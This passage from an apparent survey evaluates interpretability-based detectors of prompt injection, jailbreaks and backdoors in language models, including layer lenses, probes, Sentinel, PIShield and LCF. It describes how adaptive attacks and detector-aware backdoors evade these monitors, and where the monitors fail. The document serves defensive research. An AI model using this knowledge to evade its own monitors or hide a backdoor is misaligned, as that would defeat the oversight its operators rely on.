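One possible explanation is that the attack often failed on knowledge questions. On SciQ, Pythia 12B still answered 63% of attacked prompts correctly, and a prompt that doesn't change the answer may not change the trajectory either. The re-test makes this explanation less likely, because the attack switched the model's answer to the planted one in 93% of examples on the median task with the 8B model, and in 100% with the 70B model. Some knowledge tasks may have been below the median, but failed attacks probably can't explain all of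 the weakness.

A better explanation is that the detector learns what is normal for a particular task and does not recognise injected instructions. In a film-review task, every prompt has the same two possible answers, so clean trajectories look much alike and an unusual one stands out. In a science quiz, the options change with every question. The first option might be "granite" on one prompt and "evaporation" on the next, and their probabilities follow different paths for reasons unrelated to any attack. Clean trajectories then vary so much that a hijacked one does not stand out. The attack used the same wording on every task, so a detector that recognised the instruction itself should have done about equally well on all of them.

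This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a general-purpose chatbot, because its prompts are even more varied than science quiz questions and come with no list of answer options to track. The method is better suited to a narrow application, such as a model that sorts support tickets into six categories. Even there, the results may overstate how well it works. Both experiments compared attacked prompts with unmodified ones, so they don't show whether the detector would also flag a harmless sentence added in the same place.

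### Misleading examples

The idea for the injection test came from research on a subtler failure, in which a model follows bad examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 language models prompts containing up to 40 solved examples followed by a new question. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently swapped in others, so that, for instance, every vegetable was labelled "sport". They used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer on 14 text-classification datasets.

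Accuracy was similar in the early layers whether the examples had correct or swapped labels, then diverged abruptly. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy kept improving with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking, the term Kaya and colleagues had used for image classifiers.

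When the examples in the prompt had swapped labels, GPT-J was right 37.4% of the time on average. Removing the contribution of every layer after the 16th raised this to 47.7%. The middle layers' predictions were thus more accurate than the final layer's, but still well below the 65.5% that the full model achieved with correct examples. In the two other models for which the paper reports the same comparison, removing late layers raised accuracy by only 2.7 and 0.9 points, with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each figure. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to find the same rise and fall in accuracy across layers in three models where the logit lens works poorly.

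Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Some late heads attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Removing just five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped prompts, while removing five random heads barely helped. This is causal evidence that the model changes its answer in late layers because it copies what is in the prompt. Injected instructions are also meant to make a model copy from its prompt, and a preliminary analysis of injected prompts found the same overthinking.

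But a monitor can't measure accuracy, because it doesn't have the right answer. It can detect only that the layers disagree, which they also do on harmless prompts. Even with correct examples, stopping at the layer where the curves diverge improved accuracy on most datasets.

### Agreement at the end of a chain of reasoning

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, asked whether agreement between layers can indicate that a model has reasoned correctly. Their models wrote out a chain of reasoning and then answered "True" or "False". At the answer token, they used the logit lens to find each layer's answer $\hat y_\ell$ and computed the share of earlier layers that matched the last:

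$$\text{internal consistency}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_\ell=\hat y_L\}.$$

In a 33-layer model, if 24 of the first 32 layers agree with the final answer, the score is 0.75. Bias in the logit lens would make this raw score meaningless. In Llama-2-7B, the second-to-last layer gave "True" a probability above 90% on every question of one logic task. Xie and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each layer, so that half of the layer's answers over the whole dataset were "True". This works because they had balanced the datasets. A monitor that checks one question at a time would need thresholds from a calibration set of similar questions.

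In one puzzle about invented creatures, Mistral-7B was asked whether Polly the jompus is amenable. A chain of reasoning that used the stated rules and reached the right answer had a consistency of 0.875. Another chain relied on a rule that wasn't in the puzzle, that jompuses are impuses, and reached the wrong answer with a consistency of 0.656. Wrong chains generally had lower consistency than right ones.

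They then used the score to choose between answers. The usual method samples many chains and takes a majority vote. Xie and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question and weighted each chain's vote by its consistency. If three chains say "True" with a consistency of 0.6 each and two say "False" with 0.95 each, "False" wins by 1.9 to 1.8. The table gives average accuracy over four datasets of true-or-false questions.

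| | Single answer | Plain vote | Vote using final-layer confidence | Vote using consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.8% | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.6% |

The paper reports gains of 1.8 to 4.9 points over a single answer, but most of that improvement comes from voting. Consistency adds 0.6 to 1.7 points to a plain vote, and only 0.2 to 1.2 points to a vote that uses only the final layer's confidence. With a different prompting method, which first breaks each question into simpler ones, consistency beat final-layer confidence on only one of the four models. Learning a weight for each layer raised the averages in the last column by another 0.5 to 1.4 points, and weights learned on one logic task worked equally well on the other datasets. Agreement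 between layers helps indicate whether an answer is right, but much of that information is already in the output.

Xie and colleagues also found that writing out the reasoning lowers a model's internal consistency while raising its accuracy. A consistency threshold set on direct answers would therefore flag too many answers that follow written reasoning.

### Hallucination

Researchers have since applied the same tools to hallucination, where a model states something fluent but false. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens at three places in every layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. It keeps only the entropy of each reading and uses these values to train a small classifier on answers labelled as correct or hallucinated. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering benchmarks, the classifier's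 AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.94. When trained on one benchmark and tested on another, it averaged 0.85.

They also tested disagreement directly, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence with an upper limit, to measure how far each layer's prediction is from the final one. On Llama-3-8B, a classifier trained on these distances had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 for one trained on the entropies. Using both raised the average AUROC by less than 0.001 over the entropies alone.

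A layer can have low entropy and still disagree strongly with the final layer, for example if it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and the final layer gives "Rome" 0.9. If hallucinations often involved such reversals, the distances should have improved detection beyond what entropy achieved. In these tests, wrong answers apparently involved uncertainty within layers rather than disagreement between them. However, the comparison favours entropy, which had three measurements per layer, while disagreement had one. With the residual stream alone and a simpler classifier, entropy scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the same model, about the same as disagreement.

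Disagreement between layers performed worst on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers. The middle layers had usually already converged on the final prediction, whether right or wrong, so there was little disagreement to measure. A detector that relies on disagreement will therefore miss errors that all the layers share.

### Hard questions settle late

Disagreement between layers can also be a sign that a model is working properly. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measure how deep in the network each token's prediction settles. They compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each layer's prediction and the last layer's, and find the first layer where it falls to 0.5 or less. They call a token "deep-thinking" if that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the network, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model.

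In an example from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, predictions of words like "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while predictions of calculation results and the final answer settled in late layers. When the answer, 13, appeared again later in the text, its prediction settled in an earlier layer than the first time. A detector that flagged changes in late layers would therefore raise most of its alarms where the model was computing something.

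Responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens were also more often right. Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses per question from eight model variants on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. They sorted the responses into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and compared each group's average share with its accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.69 over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and was negative in two. Each correlation is noisy because it was computed from five points, but the direction was clear overall. Response length had an average correlation of −0.59 with accuracy.

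This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, who found that wrong answers came with more disagreement. But they measured only the answer token, after the reasoning was finished, while Chen and colleagues averaged over the whole response. A good solution may contain many tokens that take all of the network's layers to compute, followed by an answer that those steps make easy to predict. The two studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation remains untested.

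Belrose and colleagues found a similar link between depth and difficulty in Pythia 12B. For each question, they recorded the layer after which the tuned lens's top answer stopped changing, and the point in training after which the model's answer stopped changing. Questions that took longer to learn also tended to take more layers to answer, with positive correlations on all 11 tasks in their results (coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66). A calibration set of easy questions would therefore make hard ones look anomalous.

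The depth at which an answer appears to settle also depends on the lens. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared the logit lens with a full tuned lens on GPT-2. The two placed the settling point within one layer of each other on only 45% of examples, and their rankings were uncorrelated. A tuned lens learns to predict the final answer, so it can show that answer before the model has finished computing it. A defender who switches lenses has to recalibrate the detector, even if the model hasn't changed.

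## Probes at several depths of a language model

The logit lens and the tuned lens decode a layer's hidden state into a prediction of the next token. Defenders usually want to know something else, such as whether a prompt contains an injected instruction. They can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input, to predict this. Training requires labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts but does not change the language model.

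### Training a probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer's hidden state. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage and deception, gives a transcript $x$ this score at layer $\ell$:

$$s_\ell(x)=\frac{w_\ell^{\top}h_\ell(x)}{\kappa_\ell}+b_\ell.$$

Training sets the weights $w_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$. The constant $\kappa_\ell$ is the typical length of that layer's hidden states, and dividing by it puts the layers on a similar scale. If $y_i$ is $+1$ for a bad example and $-1$ for a harmless one, training minimises the logistic loss over $N$ examples:

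$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i s_\ell(x_i)}\big).$$

The function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score into a probability, so a score of 2 means an 88% chance that the example is bad. That score adds 0.13 to the sum if the example is bad and 2.13 if it is harmless. *Telling FIBS* fits a separate probe at each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

### Pooling evidence or testing for disagreement

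A defender with probes at several layers can average their scores, train one classifier on all the hidden states together, or raise an alarm when the probes disagree. For $n$ layers, the three scores are

$$S_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}s_\ell,\qquad S_{\text{joint}}=b+\sum_{\ell}w_\ell^{\top}h_\ell,\qquad S_{\text{gap}}=\max_\ell s_\ell-\min_\ell s_\ell.$$

Most multi-layer probes pool evidence with an average or a joint classifier, but neither method tests whether the layers are consistent. The joint score above is a sum with one term per layer, so strong evidence at one layer offsets weak evidence at another. A joint classifier with a non-linear step could learn to react to conflicts between layers, but it is trained only to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts.

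The invented figures below are probabilities of harm from probes at three depths.

| Prompt | Early | Middle | Late | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Plain harmful request | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Harmful request in disguise | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

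The gap flags the disguised request, which has only a middling average score. It misses the plain request because all three probes give it a high score, so a disagreement test can only supplement a pooled score. The gap also flags the harmless question about Python, where the word "kill" raises the early score.

A better disagreement test would learn from trusted prompts how scores at different depths normally relate, much as layer regression does with hidden states. It would then accept a high early score that falls by the middle layers but flag one that falls only at the end. An attacker who lowered one probe's score would also have to make the other scores consistent with it. But the test would miss an attack that made every score as low as on an ordinary question.

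Pooling more layers doesn't always help. In the safety-classification tests of *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a linear probe trained on all the layers did about as well as one trained on a single layer 80% of the way through the model. When the probe was a small neural network, using all the layers made it worse on both datasets.

### A detector that fuses five to eight layers

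Liu, He and colleagues built a multi-layer detector called Sentinel, described in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They train a small neural network, or probe, on each layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They then disguise harmful prompts, for example by adding a sentence that calls the content fictional, and record how each layer's probe responds. They start with the most accurate layer and add another only if its pattern of responses differs enough from those of the layers already chosen.

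The final classifier takes the concatenated hidden states of five to eight chosen layers as input and has fewer than 5 million parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it uses layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20.

Choosing dissimilar layers makes sense because different disguises affected different depths. In two of the models, a disguise placed before the request reduced detection mostly in the deeper layers, while one placed after it did so mostly in the middle layers. An early layer can therefore catch an attack that a late one misses. Sentinel uses these differences to select its layers, but the finished detector does not check for them.

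Sentinel's average accuracy over four benchmarks ranged from 90.5% to 93.7% across six models. When the models themselves judged the prompts, their accuracy ranged from 64.7% to 81.5%. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, scored 58.3%.

On one of those benchmarks, a mixture of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, Sentinel's accuracy was about 84% with every model. A detector that flagged every input would have scored just as well, because the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report imply that about 84% of the inputs were harmful. The same figures imply that Sentinel flagged about 96% of the harmless inputs when it ran on Llama-3.1-8B.

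The training data may explain this. The harmful examples were 1,000 captions of explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 sentences a language model wrote about happy scenes at home. Sentinel may have learned to recognise such scenes and flag everything else. It raised no false alarms on the other three benchmarks, but these consist of image-generation prompts, which resemble the training captions. Sentinel also flagged 91% of the prompts in a jailbreak benchmark, where the best of three rival detectors had an accuracy of 72%. The 91% is hard to interpret without a false positive rate.

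Liu and colleagues tested the probes against an attacker who knew the chosen layers, the probes' parameters and the threshold. The attacker appended a string of exclamation marks to a harmful prompt, then used gradients for up to 500 steps to replace them with tokens that lowered the probes' scores. The attack always succeeded against a single layer, taking 13 steps on average, but it succeeded at most 58% of the time against all the chosen layers together. The team found that changes that lowered the scores in early layers often raised them in deeper ones.

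Fusing layers clearly made this attack harder, but a detector that misses 58% of attacks is not robust. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of over 94% accuracy under adaptive attack. The attacker had to lower the score at every chosen layer, which may be harder than fooling the fused classifier's single output. However, the attack's objective didn't require the language model to comply with the request, so some of the successful prompts may have been harmless.

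In a second test, the attacker also had to keep the hidden states close to those of the original prompt, which the model had refused. This attack failed consistently, but that is weak evidence of Sentinel's strength, because the extra requirement only makes the attacker's task harder.

### Why the last layer is not the best

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how the detection of prompt injections varies across layers. Their detector reads only the external text, such as an email, and applies a linear probe to the hidden state at the text's last token. They trained a probe at every layer on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, then kept the layer whose probe did best on held-out examples. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 34 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B and layer 27 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

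The final layer was never the best, and Zou and colleagues suggest this is because its hidden state is too specialised for predicting the next token. An instruction in the middle of a long email may have little bearing on the next word, so the last layers need not retain information about it. They also found no layer that worked well in a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training, which suggests that the signal comes from that training.

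With Llama-3.1-8B, PIShield had an average false positive rate of 0.5% and missed 1.4% of attacks. With the 70B model, it missed 15% of the injections hidden in long stories. PIShield detects instructions whether or not they are malicious, so it can flag an email that legitimately asks its recipient to do something.

PIShield also missed at most 2% of injections in an adaptive test on four benchmarks, whereas Liu and colleagues' attack always defeated the single-layer probe. The attacker in the PIShield test had to both evade the probe and make the model carry out the injected instruction, and Zou and colleagues think these goals conflict. But the attacker's search ran for only 100 steps with default settings, so it may have been too weak.

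### Comparing internal signals

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five signals for detecting injections on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts with injections and 1,000 harmless ones, all in the same template of a trusted task followed by external content. Another language model judged whether each response had followed the injected instruction, so they could measure detection separately for successful and failed attacks.

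One of the signals was PIShield, adapted to read the whole prompt. Another was an exposure probe, which reads one layer just before the response begins and is trained to detect whether an agent has just encountered an injection. A role probe measures how closely the hidden states of the external text resemble those of system instructions. Attention Tracker measures how much selected attention heads attend to the external text instead of the task.

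The remaining signal came from Anthropic's Jacobian lens. Like the tuned lens, it converts a middle layer's hidden state into the final layer's terms before applying the unembedding, but it uses a different matrix:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

The derivative inside the brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change in each number in layer $\ell$'s hidden state at position $t$ changes each number in the final hidden state at position $t'$. The lens averages this table over many prompts and positions. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions, so it can reveal concepts the model might mention later. Gupta and Tembey looked for words like "injection", "fake" and "fraud" among the lens's top predictions and trained a probe on the results. Some of the readings came from the first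 20 tokens of the response, so this detector can't always act before the model starts to answer.

The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
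| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Attention Tracker performed best on successful attacks, followed by the exposure probe. PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at detecting failed attacks, and on Gemma the lens was close to chance on the successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the model to recognise and resist, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace but influences the response more. They cite a separate experiment in which a probe detected injections perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.71 for predicting which ones would succeed. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.95.

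The comparison is confounded because the successful attacks may differ from the failed ones in wording, length, source and type, and a detector could respond to any of these. Gupta and Tembey also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, adding a sentence that told the model to treat the injected text as the controlling request. The strengthened versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector that reacted to the added sentence would have appeared to detect success. The results also depended strongly on the template, which may separate the task from the external text more clearly than real agent logs do.

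### Whether probes detect attacks or surface features

A probe can use any difference between its harmful and harmless training examples, including differences in style. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets but caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two other datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

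They then replaced the harmful content while keeping the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For one dataset, the Llama-3.1-8B probe correctly classified only 21% of the edited prompts as harmless. When they rephrased the same harmless prompts, the figure rose to 96%. The probe had evidently learned the phrasing of requests in the harmful dataset.

Probes at different depths made similar mistakes. On an unseen dataset, probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 23% of the harmful prompts at the first layer, 32% at the middle layer and 42% at the last. A disagreement test would miss any mistake that all the probes share.

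Probes can also disagree for reasons unrelated to harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares probes at layers 8 and 16. The layer-16 probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.64 for the layer-8 probe. But the layer-8 probe separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.87, so it was largely detecting topic. An unusual topic could therefore cause the two probes to disagree.

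Both probes let through all 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. The attack lowered the later probe's score by 66 on average and the earlier one's by 25. Checking whether the two scores kept their usual relationship might have caught a mismatch that the separate thresholds missed, although the scores may not be on the same scale.

More varied training data helps, but probes still do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 16 of 17 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in one unseen dataset of injections against agents, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The best layer also varied between datasets,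 so a defender can't know in advance which layer will work best on a new attack.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset from the final layer's hidden state alone, and it was right 89% of the time. Removing the directions in the hidden state that best identified the dataset made the attack detector slightly worse on average, which suggests that information about style and information about harm partly overlap.

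A simple baseline can expose such shortcuts. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained probes on hidden states from six depths of a model that operates websites. For injections in a page's text or in a tool's output, the probes' AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.77. A classifier that used only four numbers, including the prompt's length and how much longer it was than the clean version, scored 1.00. For injections displayed as a banner in a screenshot, the probe scored 0.998 against clean screenshots, but it couldn't reliably distinguish the malicious banner from one containing gibberish. That comparison used only 20 pairs of images, so the probe may have detected some of the banner's meaning.

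In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) improved a probe's transfer to unseen datasets by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message. The probe read the hidden state at the end of this instruction, and the system then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the reply. Average AUROC rose by up to about 0.04. Asking the model to choose between "malicious" and "benign" worked no better on this measure than asking it to choose between the unexplained labels "A" and "B". David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

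## Anomaly scores over the whole path through a language model

Min and colleagues built Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), a detector that, unlike a probe, needs no labelled attacks. LCF learns from 200 harmless prompts how much a model's hidden state normally changes at each layer, and flags a prompt if the whole profile of changes is unusual. Min and colleagues tested the same score on backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections.

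### From hidden states to one score

LCF reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has output anything. It subtracts each layer's hidden state from the next one:

$$\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell,\qquad \ell=0,\dots,L-1.$$

This difference is what one layer's attention and feed-forward steps add to the residual stream. Min and colleagues compared 16 signals on Llama-3-8B, including cosine similarity, attention entropy and a logit-lens measure. The difference separated clean prompts from triggered ones best. *TMT* (2026) later used scaled differences of the same kind to detect backdoors in models that control robots. It trains a network to predict each difference from the current hidden state, much as layer regression does for image classifiers.

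The layer score measures how far the difference is from its usual value:

$$s_\ell=\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j}-\mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\mu_{\ell,j}$ and $\sigma_{\ell,j}$ are the average and standard deviation of the $j$-th number over the calibration prompts. Dividing by $\sigma_{\ell,j}$ gives the most weight to numbers that hardly vary on clean prompts, and Min and colleagues found the clearest signs of attack in those numbers. This distance ignores correlations between the numbers within a layer, unlike the Mahalanobis distance that Lee and colleagues used for images. For Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 numbers per layer, a full covariance matrix would have more than 8 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from 200 prompts.

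With 4,096 numbers, a typical calibration prompt has a layer score of about 64, the square root of 4,096. LCF rescales each layer's scores to z-scores, which have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the calibration prompts. It then combines the z-scores $z=(z_0,\dots,z_{L-1})$ into the aggregate score:

$$D=\sqrt{z^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}z}.$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ describes how the layers' scores vary together on clean prompts. Even this smaller matrix is hard to estimate well from 200 prompts for models with up to 48 layers. Min and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which moves the estimate towards a matrix with no correlation between layers.

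A two-layer example shows why the correlation matters. Suppose the two z-scores have a correlation of 0.8 on clean prompts. Then

$$D^2=\frac{z_0^2+z_1^2-1.6\,z_0z_1}{0.36}.$$

| z-scores at the two layers | $D$ if the layers were uncorrelated | $D$ with a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| 3 and 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 and −2 | 2.83 | 6.32 |

These two layers normally rise and fall together, so a prompt that raises both is less surprising than one that raises only one. With a threshold of 4, LCF would flag the prompts in the last two rows, while a score that ignored the correlation would flag none of the three. Including the covariance makes it easier to catch a break in the usual relationship between layers. But when the correlations are positive, it makes an attack spread over several correlated layers harder to catch, as the first row shows, although Min and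 colleagues say that it helps to catch such attacks.

LCF scores each calibration prompt with a covariance matrix estimated from the other 199 and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. This gives an intended false positive rate of 10%. If a prompt scores above the threshold, the user gets a fixed safe reply instead of the model's answer.

### Results on backdoors

Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. A triggered model either insulted the user or refused a harmless request. They used seven kinds of trigger, including a single odd word, the phrase "Current year: 2024" and a rewrite of the whole prompt in archaic English, which made 56 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was at least 97% for every model. The table gives the average rate with LCF.

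| | Headline average | All 14 combinations | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The headline averages exclude two backdoored models, one built on Llama-3-8B and one on Qwen2.5-14B, for which LCF missed about 77% of attacks. Both models produced insults on clean prompts as well as triggered ones, so LCF had little to distinguish the two by. Min and colleagues excluded them because LCF relies on a backdoor staying dormant without its trigger. The exclusion is reasonable, since an owner would probably notice the insults during ordinary testing. But LCF's false positive rates on the two models looked normal, at 11.5% and 14.5%, so there was no sign that its calibration had failed.

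In the other 54 combinations, more than 10% of attacks succeeded only twice. Both cases were refusal backdoors in Llama-3-8B, at 12% and 30%.

Fine-tuning on clean examples, a common way to remove a backdoor, left average attack success at 19% on Llama-3-8B and almost 100% on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. CleanGen compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a clean reference model. Attack success with CleanGen was 1.3% on Llama-3-8B, better than LCF's headline figure, but 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2-9B, both worse. CleanGen also requires twice the graphics memory, whereas LCF slows the monitored model by less than 0.1%.

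Reading all the layers made a large improvement on only one model. Min and colleagues also tested a version of LCF that reads just the third layer from the end. On Qwen2.5-7B, this version left an average attack success rate of 14.2%, with 70% for one trigger. On Gemma-2-9B, it did slightly better than the full version (0.1% against 0.7%), and on the other two models the averages were close. For the Llama-3-8B backdoor where 30% of attacks got past the full version, only 0.5% got past the single-layer one, so combining layers can also obscure a clear signal. The single-layer version also had a lower false positive rate on every model. The argument for using every layer is that the defender doesn't know in advance which models will behave like Qwen2.5-7B.

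LCF's false positive rate was above the 10% target in 53 of the 56 combinations. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation from using 200 calibration prompts, but random variation alone should push the rate below the target about as often as above it. A likelier cause is that each calibration prompt is used to compute the averages and standard deviations that LCF then measures it against. The method as they describe it leaves a prompt out only when estimating the covariance, so calibration prompts would score slightly lower than new ones and the threshold would be too low. A service that needs a false positive rate of 1% would also need more calibration prompts, because with 200 the threshold depends on the two highest scores.

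### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

For the jailbreak tests, Min and colleagues used the four original models, without backdoors. DAN is a template that tells the model to act as an AI with no rules, and the softer role-play prompts present the request as a creative exercise. The optimised suffixes are near-gibberish strings. The table gives the share of prompts that LCF flagged.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
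|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised suffix | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request in plain words | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean prompts (false positives) | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

The results for plain requests show that much of what LCF detects on the smaller models is the text added around a harmful request rather than the harm. The tests included no harmless prompts with the same kinds of added text, such as an innocent role-play or an ordinary question followed by gibberish, so the detection rates don't show whether LCF can tell jailbreaks from other prompts unlike those in its calibration set.

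The prompt injections came from BIPIA, a public benchmark, and covered two settings in which an assistant answers questions about emails or code. Each setting had 100 items, and each item had a clean version, a version with an inserted instruction and a version with inserted malicious code. LCF learned from the clean versions of 80 items and was tested on the other 20, rotating until every item had been tested. It detected every inserted instruction on all four models, with false positive rates of 13% to 19%.

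It also caught all the malicious code in emails, where code of any kind is unusual. It caught 43% of the malicious code among coding questions on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. In one case on Llama-3-8B, adding a command that opens a remote shell lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, further below the threshold of 5.57.

Longer injections tended to raise the score less than shorter ones, so LCF wasn't just measuring length. But Min and colleagues' printed examples all introduce the injection with a conspicuous label in square brackets, like "assistant instruction". The detector may have been reacting partly to this label, which a real attacker has no reason to include. Calibrating on a general set of instructions did not work for emails or code.

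### Different threats at different depths

Min and colleagues measured how well each layer's score alone separates bad prompts from clean ones, to find where each threat shows up. For backdoors, they divided every model into thirds.

| Model | Average AUROC, early third | Middle third | Late third | Backdoors with best layer in late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 4 of 14 |
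| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 9 of 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 11 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 10 of 14 |

DAN prompts and optimised suffixes caused their largest anomalies in the first six layers, while softer role-play caused its largest between layers 3 and 12. Prompt injections caused anomalies mostly in the middle layers. Min and colleagues suggest that strange wording disrupts the early processing of tokens, that an injected instruction competes with the user's task in the middle layers, and that a backdoor takes effect where the model produces its output. Kaya and colleagues' backdoored image classifier also went wrong mainly in its last layers.

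The pattern has many exceptions. Half of the Llama-3-8B backdoors were easiest to detect in the middle third, and the best layer for a single backdoor ranged from layer 3 to layer 45 across the four models. Instructions inserted into coding questions showed most strongly in late layers on three of the four models. The comparison is also confounded, because the backdoors were in fine-tuned models and the injection tests used their own calibration sets. Min and colleagues call the evidence for three bands preliminary. It is a good reason not to monitor only one fixed layer, but it is too weak for a defender to identify the attack type from the anomaly's depth.

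### Backdoors trained to evade LCF

Min and colleagues also trained backdoors with full knowledge of the detector, increasingly pressuring the model to keep its aggregate score low. They used the insult behaviour on Llama-3-8B with three triggers. The table shows the attack success that remained with the full version of LCF, then with the single-layer version.

| Pressure to evade | Single odd word | "Current year: 2024" | "Discussing OpenAI" |
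|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Low | 0% / 27.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Middle | 15.5% / 97% | 2% / 98.5% | 0% / 35% |
| High | 16.5% / 90% | 4% / 97% | 76.5% / 100% |

Keeping the whole profile normal is clearly harder for an attacker than hiding at one known layer. This is the paper's best evidence for reading every layer, and it is much stronger than the average results against ordinary backdoors.

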